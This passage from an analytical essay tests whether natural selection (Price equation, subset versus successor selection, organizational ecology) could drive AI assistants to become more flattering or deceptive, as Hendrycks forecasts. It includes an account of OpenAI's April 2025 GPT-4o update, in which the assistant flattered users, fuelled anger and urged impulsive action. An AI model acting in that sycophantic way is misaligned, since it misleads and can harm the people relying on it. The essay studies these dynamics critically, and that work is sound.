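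The Price equation does not require copying, reproduction, or even similarity between one iteration and the next. Gardner places no constraint on how far offspring may differ from their parents, because the transmission term accounts for any difference, as it does for the lakes. Hendrycks writes that each of Lewontin's three conditions is "formally justified by the Price equation". He agrees that the equation requires no copying or reproduction, but says it does require similarity.

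Hendrycks is right that the equation contains no reference to genes, so the mathematics allows selection outside biology. The equation also helps show why his conditions matter. Gardner rewrites the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a line fitted to fitness against the trait. If the assistants don't vary in flattery, or if flattery has no association with growth, the term is zero. If they do vary, flattery is associated with growth, and retraining doesn't cancel the effect, average flattery will change. But the equation doesn't show that AI systems meet the conditions, or that selection would account for most of the change if they did. In the invented market, retraining moved the average almost three times as far as selection did. To judge real AI systems, we would need to measure both terms from real data, as economists do when they split an industry's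 productivity growth in a similar way.

A positive selection term may not be evidence that flattery helps, either, since C may have grown because of a preinstallation deal or luck. The workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that pure chance can inflate the covariance, and the neutral model of the last section would produce a nonzero selection term almost every time. Gardner eliminates chance by replacing each member's actual growth with its expected growth, averaged over everything that might have happened. This makes the equation consistent with fitness as a propensity, but the expected growth has to come from a trial or a model.

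A selection term of zero also doesn't rule out selection. Suppose three assistants with equal shares score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and some users leave the bluntest and the most flattering for the one in the middle. With growth factors of 0.8, 1.4 and 0.8, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 0.4, but the variance falls by a fifth. Mann explains that the equation can capture this *stabilizing* selection if applied to each assistant's squared distance from the average instead of its score. He also derives a version that tracks the share of each type, for traits without a natural scale, such as whether an assistant speaks as a friend, a butler or a machine.

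### Is the equation empty?

The economist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared the Price equation to an old football joke. A player is asked how his team will win its next match and answers, "By scoring more goals than the other team." The answer is correct but uninformative. Gardner replies that it would be very informative to a child who didn't know the rules. In his view, the equation's main use is to define selection for every case at once, which no model with particular assumptions can do, and he doesn't claim that it predicts anything.

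The more technical criticism concerns the slope in Gardner's version of the selection term. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that although the equation is general, its terms can be meaningfully interpreted for simple linear models but not for others. *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) develops the point by deriving a family of similar equations, one for each statistical model of how a trait affects fitness. All of them are identities, but van Veelen argues that each is meaningful only if its model describes how the data arose.

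A straight line fitted to the three assistants' growth factors, with each assistant weighted by its users, has a slope of about 1.64, so an extra 0.1 of flattery seems to go with an extra 0.16 of growth. But the line fits badly, because growth rises by 0.2 from A to B and by 0.5 from B to C. The curve *w* = 0.9 − 1.25*z* + 3.75*z*², where *w* is the growth factor and *z* is the flattery score, passes through all three points, but its coefficient on *z* is negative. Both equations give the same selection term of 0.04, but for a new assistant with a flattery score of 0.8, the line predicts a growth factor of 1.75 and the curve predicts 2.3.

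Gardner denies that the equation assumes a straight line. However poorly the line fits, its slope multiplied by the variance gives the correct selection term, as it does in this example (1.64 × 0.0244 = 0.04). He is therefore right about the period that has already happened, though van Veelen is right about what we can learn from it. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, which covers the formula for when selection favors helping relatives, attributes the length of a closely related dispute to researchers' failure to separate whether a rule was correct from whether its terms meant anything. They argued mostly about the first.

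Hendrycks's argument is a forecast, so its terms must support predictions. This is difficult when only a few assistants have a large share of the market. Van Veelen imagines a doctor with records of everyone born in Britain with a one-in-a-million disorder over several years. She has data on the entire population, but too few cases to say with confidence how her next patient will do. Similarly, perfect records for three assistants would provide too few cases for a confident forecast.

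### What is the unit?

AI laboratories save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. Suppose a laboratory has four checkpoints, with flattery scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and releases the last because test users like it best. The average score goes from 0.45 for all four checkpoints to 0.6 for the one released. No checkpoint changed, so the selection term is 0.15 and the transmission term is zero.

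Now suppose the released checkpoint replaces the model behind an assistant that has half of all users, raising that assistant's flattery score from 0.4 to 0.6. If this assistant and its rivals all grow at the same rate, average flattery in the market rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The selection term is zero, so the whole change falls under transmission. The decision that counted as selection inside the laboratory therefore counts as transformation in the market.

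The calculations don't contradict each other, because they have different subjects. Gardner lists four things that any selection covariance involves: a unit, an arena, a character under selection and a target. In the laboratory, the units are checkpoints, the arena is the set of saved copies, and the target is release. In the market, the units are products, the arena is everything on sale, and the target is growth in users. The character is flattery in both. Some theorists go to a smaller level and treat training itself as selection among responses. Each of these analyses is acceptable, but selection at one level is not evidence of selection at another. When engineers choose a flattering checkpoint, their choice reflects their own tests, and customers may choose differently.

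The problem also arises within the market, since a company may offer several models. Okasha and Otsuka present a version of the equation that divides the selection term into a part between groups and a part within them. Biologists use it for altruism, which can cost an individual offspring while helping its group. Suppose two firms have equal numbers of users, divided evenly between two models each:

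| Firm | Flattery of its two models | Growth factors | Firm's average flattery | Firm's average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.2 and 0.4 | 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| South | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Within each firm the more flattering model does better, which contributes +0.01 to the selection term. But users are leaving South for North, perhaps because North is cheaper, and that contributes −0.02, so the overall selection term is −0.01. Someone who studied only South's customers would conclude that selection favors flattery, when across the whole market it works against it. So anyone who claims that "competition" spreads flattery has to specify whether the competitors are firms, products or versions of one product.

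### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in its ChatGPT assistant, and the assistant became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later the same week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which give enough detail to classify what the company did at each step.

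The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. During training, the company rates a model's responses using several *reward signals* and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

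Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, and the company launched the update.

| Step | Inside OpenAI | In the market for assistants |
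|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests the candidate changes separately | Selection among changes, if it rejected any | No change |
| It combines them and trains the model on the reward signals | Transformation | No change yet |
| It tries the new version on a few users | A comparison that informs selection | Slight transformation of ChatGPT |
| It launches the update (April 24–25) | Selection of the new version over the old | Transformation of ChatGPT |
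| It edits the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model (April 27) | Transformation | Transformation of ChatGPT |
| It restores the previous version (from April 28) | Selection of the old version over the new | Transformation of ChatGPT |

The market column shows no selection. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the update could make their assistant more flattering without anyone switching products. Within days it became less flattering in the same way. But neither account reports how many users ChatGPT gained from or lost to rivals, so the market's selection term for that week is unknown rather than zero.

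Market pressure may well have influenced OpenAI from within all along, because the company listened to its users in order to keep them. Hendrycks would count the launch as natural selection for this reason. But this pressure explains why OpenAI transformed its product, and the case still includes no second product that lost its users to a flattering rival.

Even inside OpenAI, it isn't clear that the launch was selection *for* flattery. The new version differed from the old one in several ways, and test users may have liked its memory or its more recent information. OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was. The training step is better evidence that feedback can produce flattery. OpenAI says that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses and likely amplified the shift, but it calls this an early assessment and blames the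 combination of changes, not user feedback alone.

Nobody at OpenAI set out to make the assistant sycophantic. The trait could have emerged in a single model with no rivals, from training on a poor mixture of signals, so the fact that it spread despite being unwanted doesn't by itself show natural selection. Testing the changes one at a time didn't reveal the problem because each looked beneficial on its own.

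Afterward, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, and said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. If it does both, flattering versions will be less likely to survive the company's internal review. To find out whether the market then favors more flattering rivals, someone would have to follow the users of several assistants for months, score each assistant for flattery before and after every update, and record which users switched.

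## Testing whether a definition of selection rules anything out

Anyone who runs such a study needs to know beforehand which results would count against selection. Hardly any would under Hendrycks's definition, because he says that AI systems meet the retention condition as long as developers copy earlier generations, learn from them, or let them influence the next generation "in any way".

### How much resemblance does selection need?

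Hendrycks states the condition as requiring new versions to resemble earlier ones, but when he argues that AI systems meet it, he treats influence as enough. Influence can occur without resemblance. If a company sees a rival lose customers because its assistant flatters them, and builds a blunt assistant in response, the rival's assistant has influenced the new one, but the new one behaves in the opposite way.

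Resemblance alone is also too weak a requirement. Every chatbot answers in sentences, so any new one resembles any old one to some degree. Biologists usually require that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population.

Suppose three assistants have flattery scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and users move toward the most flattering one, raising the average by 0.04. If the successors score 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55, the differences between them are three quarters as large, so 0.03 of the rise carries over to the next generation. Now suppose instead that every company trains its next assistant from scratch on the same data, and all three successors score 0.4. The next generation's average will be 0.4 whichever assistant users preferred, so their choices have no lasting effect. Yet Hendrycks's condition holds in both cases, because the data probably included many answers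 from earlier assistants and no successor is more than 0.2 away from its predecessor.

Hendrycks counts training from scratch as retention because developers reuse what worked before. That reuse can be retention if each company reuses its own architectures and data. But if all companies draw from the same shared pool of architectures and data, their systems will resemble that pool, and the winner of one round of competition will have no special influence on the next.

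He also argues that rapid progress doesn't undermine retention. If the AI population changed radically within a year, he would say that it had evolved quickly, because each version would still resemble the one just before it. So neither a fresh start nor a radical change counts against retention.

### Five processes

A good way to test a definition is to apply it to very different processes. This section uses five: a change in finches' beaks, firms imitating their rivals, waves sorting pebbles on a beach, and two methods of learning. *Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising beliefs when evidence comes in. *Gradient descent* trains most neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in small steps, in whichever direction improves performance.

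Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Underqualified*, adopt George Price's distinction between *subset selection* and *successor selection*. In subset selection, some members of a set remain and others go, as when a fox kills some of the hens in a henhouse or a shakeout bankrupts half the firms in an industry. The members don't reproduce, and each round removes some of the variation. In successor selection, the members have offspring, and new variants arise because copying is imperfect or combines old variants in new ways. Hodgson and Knudsen reserve the term "Darwinian evolution" for repeated cycles of successor selection.

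| Process | Subset selection? | Successor selection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch beaks | Yes | Yes | In a drought, birds with deeper beaks survive more often, and their young have deeper beaks too |
| Firms imitating rivals | Only if some firms fail | Sometimes | It depends on what the imitator acquires |
| Pebbles on a beach | Yes | No | Waves remove small pebbles, but pebbles have no offspring |
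| Bayesian updating | Only in the arithmetic | No | Probabilities change, but no hypothesis leaves copies |
| Gradient descent on one network | No | No | There is only one network, and it changes |

The pebbles are the most instructive failure. Suppose a beach has 1,000 small pebbles and 1,000 large ones, and each storm carries off half of the small and a tenth of the large. After three storms, 125 small and 729 large pebbles remain, so the large share has risen from 50% to about 85%. The large pebbles stayed because of their size, so this is selection *for* a trait. It even meets Hendrycks's retention condition, since each pebble closely resembles itself the day before. But the beach will never have a pebble larger than the largest one it started with, however many storms follow.

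The same limit applies to a market in which users only choose among existing assistants. The most deceptive assistant might win every customer, but customers' choices alone will not create a more deceptive one. Hendrycks expects AI agents to become steadily more selfish over many generations, so subset selection is not enough for his argument. His argument depends on successor selection, which requires the stronger kind of resemblance.

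Imitation is harder to classify. Aldrich and colleagues distinguish inheritance from diffusion, such as the spread of laughter or of some fashions. In diffusion, a signal may only trigger something the recipient could already do, whereas in inheritance the recipient acquires a new capacity and can pass it on. If a company tells its assistant to open each reply with a compliment because a rival's assistant does, that is diffusion. If the company learns from the rival how to train a model on users' ratings, it has a new capacity that others can learn in turn. But Aldrich and colleagues also endorse Price's general definition of selection, which includes diffusion as a special case and excludes random outcomes. So copying the compliment could count as selection even though it isn't inheritance.

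The exclusion of random outcomes is worth keeping. Aldrich and colleagues require the new frequencies to depend on the members' properties in their environment, so a lead gained by chance, as in the neutral model, doesn't count as selection.

### Learning and selection in one equation

The two kinds of learning are on the list because the mathematics of selection fits them so well. Suppose you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 80% of the time. You toss it once and get heads. The probability of heads is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.8 for a biased one, so the probability that the coin is fair falls from 50% to 5/13, or about 38%, and the probability that it is biased rises to about 62%. If two strains of bacteria start out equally common, and each cell leaves 5 descendants in one strain and 8 in the other, the strains end up with the same shares,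 5/13 and 8/13.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this match to most learning algorithms. His equation is

Δ*θ* = **M****f** + **b** + *ξ*

Here *θ* is the traits of a population or the parameters of a learning system. The *force* **f** is the slope of performance against each trait. The *metric* **M** determines how far the system moves in response. The *bias* **b** covers changes from other sources, such as the momentum that some training methods carry over from earlier steps, and *ξ* is random noise.

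Natural selection and gradient descent can produce identical numbers under this equation. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 0.8 and a relative growth factor of 0.9, and the other half has a trait value of 1.2 and a growth factor of 1.1. The variance is 0.04 and the slope of growth against the trait is 0.5, so the average trait value rises by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, from 1.00 to 1.02. Now suppose a single network has one parameter, set at 1.00, and its performance improves at a rate of 0.5 per unit increase in that parameter. If the programmer chooses a step size of 0.04, one step of gradient descent also moves the parameter to 1.02.

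The important step in Frank's derivation is the move from populations to single networks. He starts from the Price equation, writes the selection term as a variance multiplied by a slope, and then lets the population shrink toward a single point. The slope becomes a gradient. The variance shrinks to nothing, and a metric from another source, such as the programmer's choice of step size, replaces it. The equation keeps its form even though there are no longer any variants to sort.

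So the equation covers both variational and transformational change, which makes it a poor test of whether selection has occurred. It perfectly fits a single network in a laboratory, with no rivals and no customers. Frank doesn't offer it as a test. He writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and explains that in purely descriptive work, fitness is just each type's final share divided by its initial share. Predicting a final state requires the initial state and a rule for change that is not derived from the final state. For AI systems, the trial of flattering and blunt assistants would be one way to find such a rule.

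Some machine learning methods do involve successor selection. An engineer can train many networks side by side, occasionally replace a weak one with a copy of a strong one, and let the copies diverge through further training. A definition of selection helps us understand how the engineer works only if it separates this method from ordinary gradient descent.

Frank also discusses experiments in which nothing that a system learns passes to its successors. In one by Fernando and colleagues, each network in a population learned by gradient descent, and the better it performed afterward, the more it contributed to the next generation. But its successors received only the settings it had before learning. Similarly, an assistant might learn over several months to flatter a particular user. If the company doesn't use those conversations to build its next model, the learned flattery will disappear,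 even if the next model shares all of the assistant's code. So claims of retention should name the trait that is supposed to persist.

### Selection without reproduction

Hendrycks also claims that retention does not require reproduction, and some philosophers of biology support him on this. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, propose replacing heredity with *memory*, meaning stability in the distribution of variants within a population. Resemblance between parents and offspring is one source of memory, but there can be others.

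They demonstrate this with a simulation of two types of unit, A and B. The environment produces both types, and neither reproduces. But a unit can alter its surroundings so that the environment later produces more of its type, much as a beaver's dam benefits beavers not yet born. At regular intervals an extinction event kills every unit, leaving only the alterations to the environment.

In the first set of runs, the environment initially produced B at twice the rate of A, but A was better at altering its surroundings and took over every time. When only A could alter its surroundings and resources were unlimited, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B could alter its surroundings half as well as A and resources were limited, A took more than a dozen extinctions to reach a similar share.

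In another set of runs, units of B lasted 20 time steps and units of A only 10. When A was twice as good as B at altering its surroundings, the two types ended up about equally common, and A had to be four times as good to dominate. Papale and colleagues also tried a grid of 100 sites where only one site produced A at first and B could not alter its surroundings. At each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighboring site instead of dying. A became the majority across the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost replaced B after 35.

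The simulation shows that this kind of process is coherent, but not how often it occurs, because the programmers chose how strongly each type affects its surroundings. Papale and colleagues apply the idea to chemistry before the origin of life and expect it to apply to culture as well. AI might provide an example. Suppose a popular assistant fills the internet with flattering text and then shuts down. Another company trains a new model on internet text, without copying anything directly from the old assistant, and the new model is flattering too.

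Memory is a more demanding condition than Hendrycks's, which requires only influence "in any way". Memory comes in degrees, and Papale and colleagues say that with too little of it, change may become random with respect to the environment, which would make it drift rather than selection. If the mix of flattering and blunt assistants each year bore no relation to the previous year's mix, the memory condition would fail but Hendrycks's would still hold.

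Papale and colleagues' definition has its own drawback, since the pebbles on the beach seem to satisfy it. They follow Godfrey-Smith in separating explanations of how existing variants become more or less common from explanations of where new traits come from. Only explanations of new traits require the population to regenerate. Their simulation has no mutation, so, like the beach example, it can explain only how common existing variants become. Extending it to explain increasingly deceptive AI would require adding a source of new variants.

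### The dispute among economists

Economists have argued for two decades about whether principles this general explain anything. Aldrich and colleagues defend them as generalizations rather than analogies. A machine that once modeled the flow of money through an economy with water in transparent tubes relied on an analogy, and an economist could object that money differs physically from water. The laws of motion are a generalization that applies to planets, rockets and billiard balls, so the difference in size between a planet and a billiard ball is no objection to them.

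Comparing the Darwinian principles to the laws of motion slightly overstates what the principles can predict. An engineer can calculate a rocket's path from its mass and thrust, which she can measure before launch. To predict a chatbot's market share from variation, selection and retention, someone must first find its advantage over its rivals and how closely its versions resemble one another, and the three principles provide no method for finding either.

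Aldrich and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they don't claim that the principles are sufficient. Natural selection alone doesn't explain why some birds are dull and others colorful, for example, because that also depends on camouflage and competition for mates. But they do hold that any adequate explanation of a complex evolving population must include the three principles.

The claim that selection is necessary is partly a matter of definition. They say that some customs last longer or attract more imitators than others, that this needs explaining, and that any such explanation "must come under the general rubric of selection". If every explanation of this kind counts as selection, selection is always necessary. An economist who explained the same facts by habit, law or profit would count as using generalized Darwinism, knowingly or not.

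The economists Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes take a different view, often called the *continuity hypothesis*. They hold that natural selection gave humans dispositions that made culture possible and still constrain it. But economic change has its own mechanisms, such as learning, invention and the spread of new ideas, and they think describing these in Darwinian terms hides how they work. Stoelhorst (2008), in *Darwinian Foundations for Evolutionary Economics*, replies that the two positions are compatible, because generalized Darwinists also accept that biology shapes culture. He is right that they accept this, but the two sides still disagree about mechanisms.

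Aldrich and colleagues give a bolder reply in a footnote. They say that if Witt and Cordes are right that new ideas matter more than selection, then the transmission term of the Price equation is larger than the selection term. They would treat this as an empirical result and "not a test of the principles" of generalized Darwinism. But then even an economy in which learning accounted for 99% of change would not count against those principles. They add that without selection, nothing would remove useless novelties. This claim could be wrong, and it looks doubtful unless "selection" includes people changing their minds. A company can remove a bad feature from its only product because users complain, without losing any of them to a competitor.

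Critics on Witt's side of the dispute have called the three principles an "empty hull". Their best evidence comes from early twentieth-century biology, when Darwin's theory had several rivals. Neo-Lamarckians thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, supporters of *orthogenesis* thought that internal constraints push evolution in fixed directions, and *saltationists* thought that new body plans arise in sudden jumps. Most versions of these theories allowed for variation, inheritance and some selection, so the three principles didn't settle which theory was right. Biologists chose between them by studying genes, fossils and populations in detail.

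This is a serious problem for anyone who applies the principles to AI, because AI development could resemble any of those rival theories. When a company builds what its assistant learned in use into the next version, the process is Lamarckian. If the available chips and data push every developer toward similar designs, the process is closer to orthogenesis. A new training method that transforms the industry in a few months would be a jump. These possibilities support different forecasts, but all are consistent with variation, selection and retention.

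The philosopher Jack Vromen has similarly complained that Hodgson and Knudsen answer their critics by removing content from the principles until almost none is left. Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz have also argued that the program lacks explanatory content.

Hodgson and Knudsen accept that generality has drawbacks, citing Max Weber's remark that the most general laws are the least valuable. They want principles general enough to cover both nature and society, but no more general than that. So they add a narrower concept, the *generative replicator*, which carries something like a program that turns signals from its surroundings into instructions for development. They argue that some habits and routines qualify, as genes do, but that birds' nests, photocopies and much of culture do not. They reject Gers's suggestion that bicycles reproduce, since a group of bicycles, however well kept, will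 rust without producing new ones. In their view, the replicators are the relations among people who know how to use the technology.

The concept of a generative replicator might cover a copy of a model's code and parameters, but it almost certainly excludes a rival's imitation of the model's friendly tone. Hodgson and Knudsen also make a claim about generative replicators that might be false. They argue that complexity can increase without limit only where such replicators exist and errors in copying their programs are kept very low.

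### What has the framework found?

The best defense of generalized Darwinism is that a common framework unifies scattered research and helps people know what to look for. If so, it should have led economists to findings they would otherwise have missed.

Aldrich and colleagues say the framework makes researchers specify their units exactly and take history seriously. They say it also lets researchers classify kinds of selection and compare them across fields, and draws attention to isolation, which helps new species form and might do the same for languages, customs and industries. As support, they cite studies showing that firms perform differently under different regulations and financial systems. But economists could suspect that regulation affects firms without using Darwinism, and Aldrich and colleagues don't argue that the framework led anyone to those results. They acknowledge that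 the research program "is still in its infancy".

Aldrich and colleagues cite work by David Hull and others comparing selection among genes, the immune system's response to foreign substances, and learning from reward and punishment. They report that the comparison showed how hard it is to define selection in a way that covers all three "without becoming vacuous". This finding is useful, but it concerns the definition of selection rather than economies.

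Stoelhorst reaches the more specific conclusion that institutions such as property rules become units of selection only when groups of people compete with one another. Someone could test this, though his paper doesn't.

Evolutionary research on firms has produced many findings, especially on the routines that firms carry forward and on the founding and failure of organizations. But much of this research began decades before Hodgson and Knudsen coined the term "generalized Darwinism", and critics say the general version has added nothing to what economists had already achieved with a loose analogy. A defender could answer that the psychologist Donald Campbell had applied variation, selection and retention to society by 1965, and that this schema suggested good questions. That seems fair, but it would make the framework a source of hypotheses, and those about AI would need the same evidence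 as hypotheses from any other source.

Stoelhorst makes the framework more useful by narrowing what it is meant to explain. He thinks "change over time" is too broad, and that Darwinism explains how things come to fit their surroundings, how variety arises from common origins, and how complex adaptations accumulate. This kind of explanation would better suit assistants that came to flatter lawyers in one way and teenagers in another, each in the way that kept those users. A rise in average flattery would not be enough to call for it.

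Stoelhorst also borrows three conditions from the social theorist Jon Elster for explaining a feature by its benefits. Flattery meets them if it keeps users, keeping users benefits the company, and this benefit causes the flattery to continue. Elster's original list also required that the people who produce the feature not intend the benefit, and that those who receive the benefit not recognize that the feature causes it. The original list therefore excludes a company that flatters its users on purpose to keep them, while Stoelhorst's shorter list includes this case, which is the one an incentive account handles best.

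### A working rule

A definition of selection is useful for judging claims about AI if we can name an AI development, even an ordinary one, that would not meet it. The definition below passes this test, and each part comes with an example of a development that would fail it.

1. **Systems with more and less of the trait exist at the same time.** An industry whose only assistant becomes more flattering through retraining fails this.
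2. **The systems with more of it gain users or copies partly because of it.** A flattering assistant that spreads only because it comes free with a phone fails this.
3. **Their successors resemble them in that trait more than they resemble the average system.** If every company trains its next model on the same data and all the models turn out equally flattering, the market fails this.

If someone claims that selection is making AI more deceptive, we can ask which of these failures they have ruled out. A market that met only the first two parts would show subset selection, as the beach does, and users could still end up with the most flattering assistant on sale. But a forecast that assistants will keep getting more flattering also requires the third part and new variants more flattering than the old ones.

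## Finding out whether organizations and AI systems change too fast to be selected

Users can select among assistants by how much they flatter only if the differences last long enough for users to act on them. If every company retrains its assistant each month, someone who switches in March to escape flattery may find in April that the new assistant flatters as much as the old one did. Sociologists met the same problem when they applied the idea of selection to organizations, which can also change what they do before competitors drive them out of business.

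### Why organizations resist change

In the 1970s, most researchers explained the variety of organizations by adaptation, meaning that managers notice what is happening around them and adjust. *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (Hannan and Freeman, 1977) argued that organizations find it so hard to change their structure that researchers should study competition and selection in whole populations of them. This approach became known as *organizational ecology*. Suppose a country's newspapers become less partisan over a century. An organizational ecologist would expect to find that independent papers had replaced party papers, which is variational change, rather than that most party papers had turned independent.

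Hannan and Freeman explained in 1984 why organizations should be slow to change. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) summarizes their argument before testing it. The argument starts from the idea that customers, investors and staff favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle, and on June 12, 1961, it put on an extra plane for one person who didn't fit on the scheduled flight. The extra flight lost money, but the publicity more than made up for it. Accountability matters most where there is a serious risk. Patients, for instance, want a licensed doctor who follows accepted procedures, even though the procedures don't guarantee a cure.

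To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to work in much the same way from day to day, so it sets formal goals and standardizes its routines. But those routines also make it harder to change, and the people who benefit from them will defend them. Reorganizing makes an organization less reliable, at least for a while, so those that try it should fail more often. Selection then favors organizations that stay as they are, and the population changes mainly because new kinds of organization appear and old kinds fail. In this argument, selection produces inertia, and inertia in turn "makes selection a prime motor of population change", as Hannan writes.

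The theory applies to four *core* features: an organization's stated goals, its forms of authority, its main technology and its broad marketing strategy. Other features can change without much danger. Hannan and Freeman also expected organizations to become more inert as they grow older and larger.

Hannan and Freeman define an organization as having high *structural inertia* when it reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. A company that needs two years to reorganize is inert if its customers want something new every six months, but not if their wants change once in 20 years. An AI laboratory could therefore change faster than any newspaper ever has and still be inert, if its surroundings change much faster than it does.

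### Do organizations that change fail more often?

Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985. In October 1978, the government stopped controlling which airlines could enter the industry and what they charged, so the period includes an abrupt change in the airlines' environment. The study covers four kinds of strategic change: starting to carry several kinds of load, such as passengers and mail, cutting back to one kind, diversifying into other businesses, and selling off subsidiaries.

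The airlines made 89 of these changes in 23 years, and 62 airlines failed. None of the four kinds of change had a significant effect on the risk of failure. Kelly and Amburgey counted takeovers as failures, but leaving them out made no difference.

This is evidence against the theory, but weaker than it sounds. Only ten of the changes involved selling off subsidiaries, for instance, and their estimated effect is compatible with either a large increase in risk or a decrease. Kelly and Amburgey also assumed that the harm from change accumulates, so a change made in 1963 still counted in full in 1983. If the danger passes within a year or two, this method could easily miss it.

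Amburgey and Kelly used a different method with William Barnett in *Resetting The Clock* (1993), studying records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. They found that change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failure, but that the extra risk then declined. This would explain how change can be both dangerous and worthwhile. Suppose a newspaper has a 3% chance of closing each year, which gives it a 74% chance of lasting ten years. A new format raises the risk to 9% in the first year and 5% in the second. If the risk then returns to 3%, the newspaper's chance of lasting the decade falls to 68%. If readers like the new format and the risk falls to 1% instead, the chance rises to 80%. A researcher who looked only at the first two years would conclude in both cases that the change was a mistake.

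Two earlier tests, which Kelly and Amburgey review, also gave mixed results. Singh, House and Tucker found in 1986 that voluntary organizations were more likely to fail after changing their service area or sponsor, but not after changing their goals or structure. The result for goals fits poorly with Hannan and Freeman's theory, which lists goals first among an organization's core features. Haveman found in 1990 that three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure among California savings and loan associations, while five others did not.

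The evidence on age is also divided. Older airlines were less likely than younger ones to make some of the strategic changes, as the theory predicts. But older voluntary organizations and day care centers in Toronto were more likely to change than younger ones. Kelly and Amburgey point out that both are fairly new kinds of organization. AI laboratories are too, so the Toronto results may be the better guide to them.

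The finding about deregulation is the most ambiguous. Kelly and Amburgey took the theory to predict that airlines would change their strategies more often after deregulation. Instead, airlines diversified less often and sold subsidiaries less often, which Kelly and Amburgey counted against the theory. But keeping an old strategy when the rules change seems to be a good example of inertia. Many new airlines also appeared after 1978, so the industry may have changed largely through newcomers, much as organizational ecologists would expect.

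The disagreement arose partly because nobody measured how fast the environment changed. Kelly and Amburgey explain that doing so takes substantial work, and they used a single abrupt event instead. Their study therefore provides some evidence about whether change is dangerous, but much less about whether organizations change more slowly than their surroundings, which is how the theory defines inertia.

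### Later versions of the theory

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003), in *Cascading Organizational Change*, say that research generally supports the theory's basic insights. That is a generous summary of the tests above, though they had another decade of studies to draw on. They also acknowledge, citing Barnett and Carroll (1995) among other reviews, that researchers had counted a very wide variety of features as core. This makes the theory too hard to refute, because someone who finds that a change was harmless can decide that the feature wasn't core.

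Their solution is to drop the list and ask how far a change spreads. When one unit of an organization changes its rules, other units may no longer comply with them and have to change too, which can affect further units. After General Motors adopted a plan to decentralize in 1920, for example, it had to work out new policies on products, coordination and finance. While such changes are under way, an organization misses opportunities and its resources decline, so it is more likely to fail. The expected danger is greater if the units depend on one another in complicated ways and if each is slow to respond. A researcher could map these dependencies before a change takes place, so this version is easier to test fairly.

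In *The evolution of inertia* (2004), the same three researchers prove that selection favors inertia in their model, raising the median level in a closed population over time. The proof doesn't show that any real industry meets the model's assumptions. The AI industry, for example, isn't closed, so a steady supply of flexible newcomers could keep the median low.

### Is organizational ecology Darwinian?

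Hannan and Freeman presented their approach as Darwinian. In *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, Reydon and Scholz (2014) repeat their 2009 objection that the approach is incompatible with Darwinism because the populations it studies cannot evolve.

Their first reason is that organizational ecologists define a population as a set of organizations with the same form. If the population is "printed newspapers", a newspaper that moves entirely online has left it. The population can then never evolve into anything else, because any organization with a new form falls outside it by definition. Biologists instead define populations by descent and mating, so distant descendants can look nothing like their ancestors and still belong to the same lineage.

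Reydon and Scholz's second reason is that organizations "do not breed at all". A successful newspaper doesn't leave offspring that resemble it, as a successful finch does.

Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, agrees that defining populations by form is a mistake and that organizational ecology has no account of inheritance. She notes that Hannan and Freeman admitted they had not tried to supply one. But she concludes that the approach is an incomplete Darwinian account, which others could complete. Her argument uses the philosopher David Hull's distinction between *replicators*, which pass on their structure largely intact, and *interactors*, which deal with their environment as a whole. In biology these are genes and organisms, and Dollimore suggests that in business they are routines and firms, so that when some firms do better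 than others, the more successful firms' routines spread.

Reydon and Scholz accept that routines might be replicators, but object that nothing makes a firm's routines pass mainly to other firms of the same kind, as a finch's genes pass only to finches. Dollimore answered the online version of their article with examples in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2013). Employees in the disk drive industry left to start their own firms and took their know-how with them. Franchises such as McDonald's copy a proven formula as exactly as they can. She also describes mergers as a form of "mating".

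Mergers are a poor example, since they usually turn two firms into one. The other examples do refute the claim that organizations never breed, as does an example from AI, where former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic. But a few examples don't show that most new firms have a parent, or that they resemble it more than they resemble the average firm. Organizational ecologists still have to show this, as Reydon and Scholz argue, but Dollimore is right that they could. The objection therefore seems to show that the theory is incomplete, but not that it is incompatible with Darwinism.

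The dispute has little bearing on whether some firms outlast others, because subset selection needs no offspring. Competition could close every company with a blunt assistant even if no AI company ever had a descendant. The dispute matters much more for Hendrycks's forecast that agents will become steadily more selfish, which depends on successor selection.

### What changes fast in AI, and what doesn't

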